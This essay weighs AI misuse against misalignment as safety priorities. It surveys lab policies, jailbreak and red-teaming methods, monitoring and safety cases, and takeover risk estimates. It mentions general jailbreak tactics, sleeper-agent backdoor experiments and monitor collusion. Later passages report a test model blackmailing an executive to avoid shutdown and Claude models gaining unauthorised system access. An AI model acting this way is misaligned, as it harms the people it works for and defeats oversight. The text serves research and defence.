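By July 2026 the policy had four thresholds. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons. The first applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second to models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to create new ones. Cyber operations, which METR had listed for the 2025 version, had no threshold of their own. The third applied to misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets and that are capable of some subterfuge. Anthropic expected this to matter first inside AI companies, where such a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

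The fourth threshold, automated research, involves both misuse and misalignment. For models at that level, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that no user could cause a catastrophe with them and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own. It also recommends controls on the developer's employees, including the chief executive. This goes further than Google DeepMind, which relies on baseline controls against misuse by staff.

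Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that one company cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors do not act. Anthropic's own plans are more concrete for misuse than for misalignment. It promises to maintain its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft. At the misalignment threshold, it promises mainly to report on its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It commits to systematic alignment assessments only at the threshold for automated research.

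## The case for treating misuse as an equal technical problem

The argument for giving misuse equal standing has four premises. Capable AI models will let many more people cause severe harm. The institutions that prevent such harm today work only while the harm is difficult to cause and easy to detect. The company that develops a model controls who can use its dangerous capabilities. Nobody yet knows how to exercise that control reliably, which makes doing so a research problem. Shah and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument, though not as a list of premises.

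### The four premises

Societies are fairly good at preventing deliberate harm on a large scale. Police stop some attacks before they happen, and the threat of prison deters most people from trying. Shah and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both protections. A capable model could give its user expert knowledge of weapons and the equivalent of a large workforce, so more people could cause severe harm, and with fewer accomplices. For example, a person who can use one car as a weapon today might be able to use a fleet of cars with enough automation.

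AI could also help attackers avoid surveillance or help the police find them, and Shah and colleagues leave open which side would gain more. They are more confident that laws, norms and monitoring will take time to adapt to a technology that changes this quickly. They worry most about fields where attackers have a natural advantage, such as biology, where a contagious agent spreads without further effort and the barrier to entry is fairly low. They consider chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons less of a concern.

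Much of this was a forecast. Most publicly known misuse in April 2025 involved manipulating information, such as deepfakes of politicians or scam calls impersonating someone, and early evidence suggested that the models of the time gave no meaningful help in causing severe harm. Shah and colleagues wanted to prepare anyway. Developers can handle most risks by releasing a product in stages and fixing what goes wrong, but they cannot responsibly wait for a catastrophe before acting.

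The premise about control applies to models that outsiders can use only through the developer's API, such as GPT-3 in 2020. The developer can then refuse a harmful request before anyone acts on it, an opportunity the police rarely have. The developer loses that control if someone steals the model's weights.

Misuse and misalignment both involve an adversary that will search for a case the testers missed, though Shah and colleagues do not claim that the two are equally likely.

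### How Google DeepMind proposes to block misuse

The fourth premise, that blocking access is an open research problem, is easiest to judge by following Google DeepMind's method from start to finish.

In threat modelling, specialists describe who might want to misuse a model and how its help could take them from intention to actual harm. The company uses these descriptions to identify which capabilities to worry about, and the level at which each would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools that person already has.

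Testers then run **dangerous capability evaluations** to check whether the model has reached that level. They may give it multiple-choice questions or a practical task, or run an "uplift" trial, which measures how well people can do something difficult with the model's help. These tests are all indirect, because nobody can ethically ask an amateur to build a biological weapon. Testers can instead see whether a model helps an amateur pass an exam on how to make a pathogen.

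A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Shah and colleagues cite work in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. There is always another technique to try, so they call the appropriate amount of effort an open question.

If a model is dangerous, the company can train it on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. The model has to learn to tell harmful requests from similar innocent ones, because a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. The training also seems to be shallow, since researchers have found that most of its effect comes from changing the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's reply.

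Users can still get a model to give help it has learned to refuse, using inputs called jailbreaks. They might ask the model to play a character without rules, or hide the request inside a maths problem. Developers can collect jailbreaks and train the model to resist them, but a similar problem in image recognition remains unsolved. Researchers have written over 9,000 papers in a decade on images designed to fool image-recognition systems, and an attacker with full access to such a system can still fool it easily. Shah and colleagues conclude that it might not be possible to make a model totally robust to jailbreaks.

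It would be better if the model did not have the dangerous knowledge at all. Developers could filter it out of the training data, though sorting every document is expensive and some errors are likely. They could also try to remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning. Ideally, restoring the capability would then take as much work as creating it in a model that never had it. Researchers dispute whether any current method removes knowledge or only makes it harder to reach.

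Because the model will sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, the company also monitors how people use it. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, is fast and takes little compute. A separate language model that reads the conversation is slower but can detect more. Human reviewers are the slowest but may be harder to trick. These methods tend to fail in different cases, so Shah and colleagues recommend combining them, for example by sending only uncertain cases to a more expensive checker. Once the company detects attempted misuse, it can end the conversation, tell the model to refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model.

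Monitoring is harder when customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). Even fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can remove safeguards.

Some dangerous capabilities are also useful to legitimate researchers. A company could restrict access to people who have proved their identity and explained their purpose, much as banks have to check who their customers are. The experience of banks suggests that some people would try to get around these restrictions. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments to stay below the limit, and the authorities made that a crime.

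None of these measures works against someone who has stolen the model's weights. Companies can limit which employees have access to the weights, and for how long. They can also run the model on hardware that keeps it encrypted outside the processor, although doing this throughout training would require large changes and make the engineers' work harder. An attacker may not need to break in, because researchers have shown that someone who only sends queries to a model can work out approximate weights or details of its design.

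**Societal readiness.** AI can also help protect potential victims. Shah and colleagues suggest using it to fix flaws in power utilities' software or to detect new epidemics from genetic material in wastewater. Such measures would reduce the damage even if an attacker obtained a dangerous capability.

Finally, the company asks a red team to try to defeat its protections. The team identifies the assumptions behind the company's written argument that the protections are sufficient, then looks for cases where those assumptions fail. For example, they might split a harmful request into many questions that each look innocent. Because real attackers may put in much more effort, the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

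Several of these steps are adapted from security, banking and content moderation, which fits the view that misuse is partly an ordinary security problem. But jailbreak resistance, unlearning and capability testing all raise unsolved questions about how models learn, which are for machine learning researchers to answer.

### Two kinds of safety case

The red team attacks a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is not capable of giving dangerous help, or that it is capable but the safeguards have held up under testing.

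A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. A company wants to know whether either of its two models, A and B, could help an untrained person attack a water supplier's control systems. All the numbers below are invented.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a company could argue that its model cannot help with cyberattacks. The company starts with the easiest plausible attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to enable harder ones. It then chooses exercises that require the same skills, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text.

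Suppose cybersecurity apprentices solve 40% of the exercises, model A alone solves 15%, and novices working with it solve 20%. The company can then argue that model A does not raise a novice to the level of an apprentice.

The scores are only part of the evidence. Experts have to confirm that the company has found the easiest attacks and that the exercises resemble them. The testers have to show that they elicited the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to list the ways the argument could fail, or "defeaters". If real water suppliers ran older and weaker software than the practice systems, for instance, a low score would prove little. The company cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so it also needs a plan to watch for them after release and respond, which is difficult if it has published the model's weights.

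This argument is the simpler of the two because it does not depend on safeguards, but it no longer holds once models become capable enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to rely on it and later ones to argue that dangerous capabilities will not lead to unacceptable harm.

**The protections held under testing.** Model B is more capable, and novices who work with it solve 55% of the exercises. The company now has to show that its safeguards are good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could.

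Experts write a set of harmful requests that a real attacker would need to make. A red team tries to get useful answers to them from the protected model, and the company records how long this takes. It then estimates whether the delay is enough to matter, using a formula for the expected harm in a year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts in a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Safeguards lower this average because attackers spend part of their time on jailbreaks.

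If the red team finds that the safeguards triple the time an attack takes, an attacker would need three months with the protected model to do what would take one month with an unprotected one.

| Time spent on an attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success without AI | With model B, unprotected | With model B, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 4 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
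| Six months | 1 | 2% | 10% | 2.5% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.04** | **0.41** | **0.065** |

Model B would add 0.37 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.025 with them, on top of the 0.04 that would happen anyway. If each attack causes $400 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the expected extra damage from $148 million a year to $10 million. The company could release the model if it had set its limit at, say, $20 million a year.

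This argument needs far more evidence than the one for model A. The red team has to be at least as skilled and well funded as the attackers, who Clymer and colleagues assume are novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Its members should be paid for breaking the safeguards and should not own shares in the company. A separate test has to measure how easily a banned user can open a new account. The company also has to show that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, so even a safety case about misuse relies partly on a claim about the model's alignment.

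Testing has to continue after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if somebody published a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard at once. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a company that could respond within one month would be in time. Such a response would come too late for an attack that needs only a few requests or a few days.

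The numbers are the weakest part. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and many of its inputs are expert judgements. Goemans and colleagues had decided against a numerical limit on risk because it would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. The comparison between the protected and unprotected model is more reliable than the totals. If the company in the example had misjudged the number of attempts, both damage figures would change, but the safeguards would still remove about 93% of the added risk. That percentage depends on the red team's results and the estimated chances of success.

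### Amodei's five risks

Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper on accidents, now runs Anthropic. On 26 January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. He lists five risks:

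- The AI systems might act against humanity by themselves.
- Individuals or small groups might use them to cause destruction.
- Powerful actors might use them to seize or keep power.
- They might disrupt the economy.
- Rapid progress might have harmful indirect effects.

Two of the five risks are forms of misuse. The first is misuse for destruction. Amodei argues that people able to cause mass death have rarely wanted to. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill and discipline. An AI model that guided the loner through every step would provide the expert's abilities, removing the protection that comes from motive and ability rarely occurring in the same person.

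Amodei is most worried about biology. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This estimate is much more worrying than the assessment Shah and colleagues gave that April, although it comes from one company and Amodei qualifies it with "perhaps".

Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would carry out such an attack even if they could, since it would take months and attackers might well infect themselves. He does not expect attacks as soon as they become possible. But he considers people's reluctance flimsy protection, because the motive only has to arise once among millions of people over several years.

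He thinks the danger from those who seek power is probably even greater. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Armed drones and automated surveillance would remove that limit. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among possible offenders, followed by democratic governments, other states with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. This is wider than Google DeepMind's definition of misuse, which covers only harm against the developer's intent. The problem is more often called concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain control that others cannot check.

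The two kinds of misuse also need different remedies. Amodei relies first on technical safeguards to stop small groups. Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and in some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. He mainly proposes political measures against those who seek power, such as refusing to sell advanced chips to China and setting legal limits on domestic surveillance. His essay strongly supports the view that misuse matters as much as misalignment, but only misuse by small groups looks like a technical problem for a laboratory.

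*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The business news site Quartz noted that the essay also reads as a positioning statement by a chief executive who presents his own company as the one that worries about AI's risks. That is a good reason to want independent checks of Anthropic's measurements, but it matters less for the argument about ability and motive, which readers can assess for themselves.

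### Is misuse a matter for law and policing?

Someone could accept that misuse is dangerous and still object that stopping criminals is the job of governments. Car makers, for example, do not try to prevent their cars from being used in bank robberies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model lacks. The same email asking an employee to pay an invoice may be routine or fraudulent. They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they still see some use in red teaming. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that some protections belong in the model and that developers have to judge each case. The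 Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* sets out both sides and finds many of the criticisms of model-level controls compelling.

This objection is strong against a plan that relies on refusal training alone, but weaker against Google DeepMind's method, most of which operates outside the model. Account histories, identity checks and statements of purpose supply some of the missing context. The objection is also stronger for fraud than for biological weapons, where detailed instructions are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. And punishment is a poor answer to an attack that could kill millions, especially if the attacker does not expect to survive it.

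Shah and colleagues still concede much to the objection. They rate governance at least as highly as the technical work, and give misuse as their example. If one developer protects its model and another does not, an attacker can use the unprotected one. Amodei similarly worries that any company could drop its classifiers to save money.

In January he wanted governments to begin by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, but he has since asked for stronger laws. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that the risks have now arrived, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. It proposes that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that governments have the power to block a release, as aviation authorities can with aircraft.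 Such a law would make the technical work more necessary, because a regulator would need reliable tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold before deciding whether to block it.

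## The case for putting misalignment first

Some safety researchers agree that misuse is dangerous but think misalignment should come first, for several reasons. An AI takeover could be permanent, while societies recover from most crimes. Companies have their own incentives to prevent misuse, so extra researchers may do more good elsewhere. Officials find misuse easier to understand, which may draw more effort to it than it deserves. Talk of misuse also encourages people to think of AI as a tool, which can lead them to overlook the chance that it acts on its own.

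### A takeover could be permanent

Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors on the 2016 paper about accidents, is now one of the best-known people warning of an AI takeover. He led alignment research at OpenAI, now heads the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

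Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'* that he is concerned because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. This is the specification gaming that Shah and colleagues describe.

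Christiano puts the risk of a takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He sees a higher chance, one in three, that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. If companies press ahead as fast as they can, Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

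These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. They also aren't enough to rank misalignment above misuse, since misuse might be just as likely. The ranking depends on whether people could recover afterwards. The survivors of a terrible crime can arrest the criminal, repair the damage and change the rules, but nobody would be able to do any of this after a takeover.

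Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that somebody uses AI to kill a million people and a 0.1% chance of an AI takeover that kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is 100,000 from the attack and about 8 million from the takeover. Someone who compares risks by expected deaths could therefore think Christiano's 10% estimate for takeover is a hundred times too high and still put misalignment first. The argument will be less convincing to people who don't trust small, unverifiable probabilities.

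The other half of the severity argument is that the danger from misuse is limited. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, calls misuse through an API a relatively small problem. He argues that a company only has to make sure its model gives attackers no more help than they could get from stolen models, models with published weights, or competitors' models with weak safeguards. He thinks developers largely know how to do this. He also expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and says that in the worst case companies could stop offering their models widely.

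This reasoning works best for cybercrime. A criminal would probably need an enormous number of requests to cause damage on a national scale, and victims would complain long before that. An AI system that had escaped from its developer would be harder to stop, because it would have no customer account to close. But the reasoning works poorly for biological weapons, which worry Amodei and Shah and colleagues most. An attacker might need help only a few times, and the epidemic could be the first thing everyone noticed.

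Some other kinds of misuse could also have permanent effects. A dictator with AI surveillance and armed drones might never lose power. Someone might also set an AI system loose on purpose, which Shah and colleagues count as misuse even though the result would be a takeover by the AI.

The theft of model weights also complicates how these writers define the problem. Stein-Perlman considers it a much larger problem than misuse through an API, and thinks companies are not on track to solve either theft or misalignment. Christiano worries about theft too. According to Patel, he wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

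Stein-Perlman ranks preventing misalignment and the theft of model weights above preventing customers from getting dangerous help. Google DeepMind classifies harm that a thief does with stolen weights as misuse, so his position is narrower than "misalignment before misuse".

### Harm that comes sooner

One reply to the severity argument is that misuse is already hurting people. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* lists fraud schemes, attempts to create malware and the theft of Mexican government data, all involving Anthropic's Claude. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current technology. But her criticism only partly supports the laboratories' misuse agendas, because those agendas also concentrate on catastrophes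 and her examples of neglected harm include ordinary chatbot errors.

If a takeover were decades away, timing would be a strong reason to work on misuse first, because researchers could turn to misalignment later. If Christiano is right about the next three years, they may not have time to do that. Misalignment research might also take longer to produce results, in which case it would have to start earlier even if misuse caused harm first.

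Misuse could still affect how well people handle misalignment. A deadly attack using an AI model might push governments into hurried decisions about the whole industry. They might restrict powerful models, or they might blame a foreign rival, take over the laboratories' work in secret and speed it up. It's hard to know which is more likely, but even someone who cares only about preventing an AI takeover has some reason to prevent such an attack.

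### What companies would do anyway

The neglect argument is based on the premise that a researcher adds little by joining a project that a company would have completed anyway. If a customer used a company's model to build a weapon, the company could expect lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of other customers, so it has good reasons to pay for safeguards even if its managers care only about profit. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* found 32 vacancies at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including specialists in explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime.

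The argument assumes that companies respond to these incentives, and some have responded much less than others. When Stein-Perlman reviewed four companies in August 2025, he found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their safeguards against biological misuse, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own. xAI said its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak, yet the model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. He acknowledged that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow. An attacker can choose the least protected model, so good incentives at one company are not enough to prevent misuse.

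The commercial argument also applies to alignment. Customers want models that follow their instructions, as OpenAI found when developers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3. Misaligned behaviour can also embarrass a company. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without their cyber safeguards, and a third party's error had left them connected to the internet. A month later the company set out its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

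Those who put misalignment first can answer that companies will fix only the problems they see. A model that ignores instructions annoys its users immediately. A deceptively aligned model would behave well until it had a chance to take power, so customers would not complain and the company would lose no sales. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends external auditors because important alignment problems may be difficult to detect. It also recommends that developers make clear whether each alignment method will keep working as systems become more capable.

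Some evidence suggests that commercial incentives have not been enough. *AI 185 preference cascade* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that alignment was not keeping pace with capabilities and that people were quickly losing the ability to monitor models. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to align its products. The neglect argument is therefore fairly convincing for hidden misalignment, but much less so for misalignment in general.

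### Problems that officials can understand

Another argument for putting misalignment first is that misuse is easier to explain. A minister who has never used a language model can understand that a terrorist might ask one for help with a virus. It takes longer to explain why a system that passed every test might still have goals that nobody gave it. If governments and managers fund the work they understand, misuse will attract more effort than its importance justifies.

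Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the factual part of this claim in the center's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. He writes that officials have begun to notice and act on misuse but know less about misalignment. He gives no data for the comparison, but it fits the summaries of the 2023 Bletchley summit, where participants described misuse as an existing problem and loss of control as a possible future one.

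Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, makes a more radical version of the case. Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and so are unlikely to release an AI system until the problem is solved. An "illegible" problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so leaders may release the system anyway.

Suppose a company's new model has a legible problem, which is delaying its release, and an illegible one. If researchers solve the legible problem, the company releases the model sooner, leaving less time to deal with the illegible one. Dai concludes that work on very legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. But making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

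Dai's argument was prompted by the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. It doesn't mention misuse, but some readers applied it to misuse. One commenter wrote that the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI. Another assumed that jailbreak resistance and unlearning were both legible problems.

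The argument also counts against a lot of work on misalignment. A commenter on Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, observed that alignment work at AI laboratories is almost by definition work on legible problems. If Dai is right, a researcher should choose obscure problems over well-known ones, whether they concern misuse or misalignment. Moving people from misuse to the laboratories' existing alignment projects would not shift them to obscure problems.

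Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for legible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release models regardless, solving a legible problem does not make them release sooner, and Dai's argument against such work mostly fails.

Dai also considered an objection associated with Christiano, that researchers may need to solve a legible problem before they can reach a less legible one. For example, they might learn from aligning current models how to align systems too capable for people to supervise. Dai asked in reply whether some even less legible problem would be better to work on. The same objection could apply to misuse, if developers learned from building safeguards against hostile users how to restrain hostile AI systems.

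Some researchers have also tried to make misalignment more legible to policymakers. In an Anthropic experiment described by CSIS, a model working for a simulated company read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment science team saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Musheno warns that such staged tests are easy to misread, since they do not show how deployed models ordinarily behave. But the tests give officials a concrete story about misalignment, when before they had such stories only about misuse.

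*AI 185 preference cascade* reports that two American politicians, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in September 2026. They are only a small part of the government, but their proposal weakens the claim that officials understand only misuse.

### AI as a tool

The remaining argument is about the categories themselves, such as the three on OpenAI's page of March 2025. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thinks most of the page is very good but objects to an assumption he finds throughout it, that AI will remain a "mere tool".

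If AI is a tool, a safety plan has to make it do what its user intends, stop bad people from using it, and help society adjust. Mowshowitz doesn't expect powerful AI to stay a tool for long. He expects people to give goals to systems that have none and to let systems that only answer questions act on their own. He also expects people to remove human supervisors once they no longer add anything useful, because competitors who do so will work faster.

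Mowshowitz finds the assumption in OpenAI's definitions. One of OpenAI's examples of misalignment is an AI that takes actions "on behalf of its user" with unintended consequences. He points out that a misaligned system might act against its user, or soon have no real user at all. OpenAI's account of societal disruption likewise describes the wrong people or regimes gaining power but omits the possibility that people in general lose power to AI.

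Mowshowitz also criticises the category of misuse. OpenAI defines it partly by whether people break the law, but illegality is not the main reason people object to making a new virus. Separating misuse from "use" can also hide the harm done by ordinary use. He expects much of what people want to do with AI to have harmful side effects when millions do it at once, even if none of them does anything OpenAI would forbid.

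This criticism is persuasive about OpenAI's wording, though OpenAI does include undermining human control among its examples of misalignment. The criticism less clearly supports putting misalignment first. Mowshowitz mainly fears that people will hand more and more decisions to AI because each step makes sense locally, and he says this need not involve either misuse or misalignment. In Google DeepMind's scheme it would be a structural risk, a category Shah and colleagues leave out. His argument is a reason to worry about risks outside both categories.

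The criticism also applies less to Google DeepMind's paper. Shah and colleagues discuss misuse at length, and they also describe a misaligned system as an adversary and plan for one that deliberately takes power from people. A laboratory can evidently address misuse without treating AI as only a tool.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that OpenAI understates how hard alignment is and how much depends on it. The response does not discuss misuse. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it as the work of a single author who does not speak for the whole organisation. OpenAI's page mentions "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" but not human extinction, which OpenAI had discussed openly in the past. The page also omits OpenAI's earlier statement that its current alignment techniques would not work for superintelligence.

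The response gives most weight to OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help solve alignment. An AI system would have to be very capable to do that, and at some level of capability it could also cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows how far apart those two levels are, or which comes first. The response argues that a company with such a plan has to prove it is safe, but that OpenAI's page puts the burden of proof on critics.

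If this is right, a list that puts misalignment beside phishing and social tension could mislead readers about how large the danger from misalignment is. But the fault would lie in what OpenAI wrote under the misalignment heading, and OpenAI could fix it by writing a longer and franker account, without spending less on misuse.

### Which team should a researcher join?

These arguments came up in a practical decision in 2025, when Dave Orr advertised for machine learning experts in the forum post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. Orr had just left Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's Safeguards team, which builds classifiers and probes that check every turn of a conversation with Claude Opus for dangerous content. He called this a hard research problem, especially for cyberattacks, where legitimate security work looks very much like an attack.

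One commenter replied that most people who could do the job could do something better, such as reducing the risk from misalignment. The commenter argued that misuse was less dangerous than misalignment, and that misuse through an API was closer to being solved. Anthropic's safeguards would also prevent only a small part of this misuse, because attackers could use models with published weights, which were some 6–12 months behind the best, or steal a better one. Most of the remaining risk came from other companies' models. Anthropic's work on misuse was unlikely to protect those models, whereas its alignment research might make several companies safer.

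Someone replying from Anthropic's side fully endorsed working on alignment but disputed the last point. They argued that good safeguards at one company can put pressure on others to match them, and said that Anthropic's work had influenced them while they were at Google DeepMind. Anthropic also planned to keep publishing its safeguards research so that other laboratories could copy it.

Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the work might also help against misalignment, since the methods are similar. For example, a classifier that flags dangerous requests from users has much in common with a monitor that flags dangerous actions by an AI system. The commenter added that work on safeguards might also make it politically easier to get similar measures against misalignment adopted.

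This commenter had no firm estimate of how much safeguards work would also help with misalignment, but thought a substantial amount was plausible. The benefit might even be comparable to that of doing "somewhat thoughtful work" on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially if the researcher deliberately chose safeguards that also apply to misaligned models. This guess, from someone who knows the field but cited no measurements, weakens the case against joining the Safeguards team, because the same person could make progress on both problems. Even so, the commenter advised people who mainly want to prevent misalignment to choose the alignment science team by default, unless they were much better suited to safeguards or had found an especially exciting project there.

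## The case against dividing misuse from misalignment

Ranking misuse against misalignment assumes that they are separate problems. Richard Ngo, who developed his argument while working at OpenAI, thinks researchers should stop separating them, because a harmful AI agent behaves much the same whether following a person's orders or its own goals. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks the word "misuse" hides the difference between terrorists and people who already hold power. Blocking hostile customers does nothing about a company head or a government that uses AI to take control of a country.

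### The same events after a different first step

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk he called a provocation, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He noted that the other speakers disagreed about whether AI risk has three types or four. All of them included both misuse and misalignment.

His reason is that AI systems are changing from tools into agents. A person who wants to do harm can tell an agent to do something without guiding it through each step. The agent's behavior would then look much the same as if it had chosen the goal itself, "except for the very first bit".

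Suppose an AI agent rents servers under false names, copies itself onto them and pays the bills through fraud. A criminal may have told it to do this, or it may have acquired the aim in training. Either way, the banks would see the same transactions, and the police would have to find and shut down the same copies.

The first step matters more to the developer, which can act before it happens by training the model to refuse the criminal or by closing his account. Neither measure would help if no criminal was involved, because the fault would lie in the training. Ngo answers that a developer who tries hard to prevent misuse will also do much of the work of preventing misalignment.

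Some writers had already debated a similar distinction in the 2023 discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. Rob Bensinger argued that if someone tries to become a dictator but fails to align the AI, the result is an accident, because it doesn't matter what the person wanted if they can't achieve it. That supports Ngo in one case, though Bensinger wanted to keep the distinction in general. Steven Byrnes defended it on practical grounds. When he warns that AI might kill everyone, newcomers tend to assume he means somebody will want it to, however often he tells them otherwise. A single category for both cases would make that misunderstanding harder to correct.

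### Three technical comparisons

Ngo compared three problems in preventing misuse with three in preventing misalignment. The Google DeepMind paper, which appeared six months later, describes both kinds of work in enough detail to check his comparison.

Developers monitor users for misuse and models for misalignment. Ngo expects much of the infrastructure to overlap, and what Shah and colleagues propose largely supports this. For both problems, they recommend monitors that use few resources and pass doubtful cases to monitors that use more.

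Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for misalignment differ more in what happens after an alarm. If a customer seems dangerous, the company can end the conversation. But a misaligned agent may be running something when the alarm is raised. If it is steering a car towards a wall, for example, something else has to take over, and Shah and colleagues say it is not clear how to provide such a fallback for general-purpose AI. The monitor is also often an AI model. A hostile customer has to fool it, but if the monitor is itself misaligned, it might deliberately ignore what another misaligned model does. Shah and colleagues suggest testing monitors for such collusion with realistic invented examples of bad behaviour.

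Ngo also compared deceptive alignment with backdoors. A model has a backdoor if somebody has secretly trained it to behave differently when it receives a particular input. A deceptively aligned model might also change its behaviour radically in certain situations, and the developer has to discover this beforehand.

Shah and colleagues review experiments that show how closely misuse and misalignment are related. Hubinger and his co-authors trained coding models to insert security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. After further training to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models still inserted the flaws whenever the prompt mentioned 2024. In an experiment by Marks and others, a red team gave a model a hidden objective and trained it not to reveal it. Several auditing teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without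 those samples failed.

The comparison between planted backdoors and bad goals that a model develops by itself works well for detection, since researchers study hidden goals by planting them. They don't yet know whether their methods would find a goal that arose by itself, which might have no fixed trigger. The comparison is weaker for prevention. Planting a backdoor requires access to the model or its training data, so a company can guard both, but guarding the data does not stop a model from learning a bad goal from badly designed rewards.

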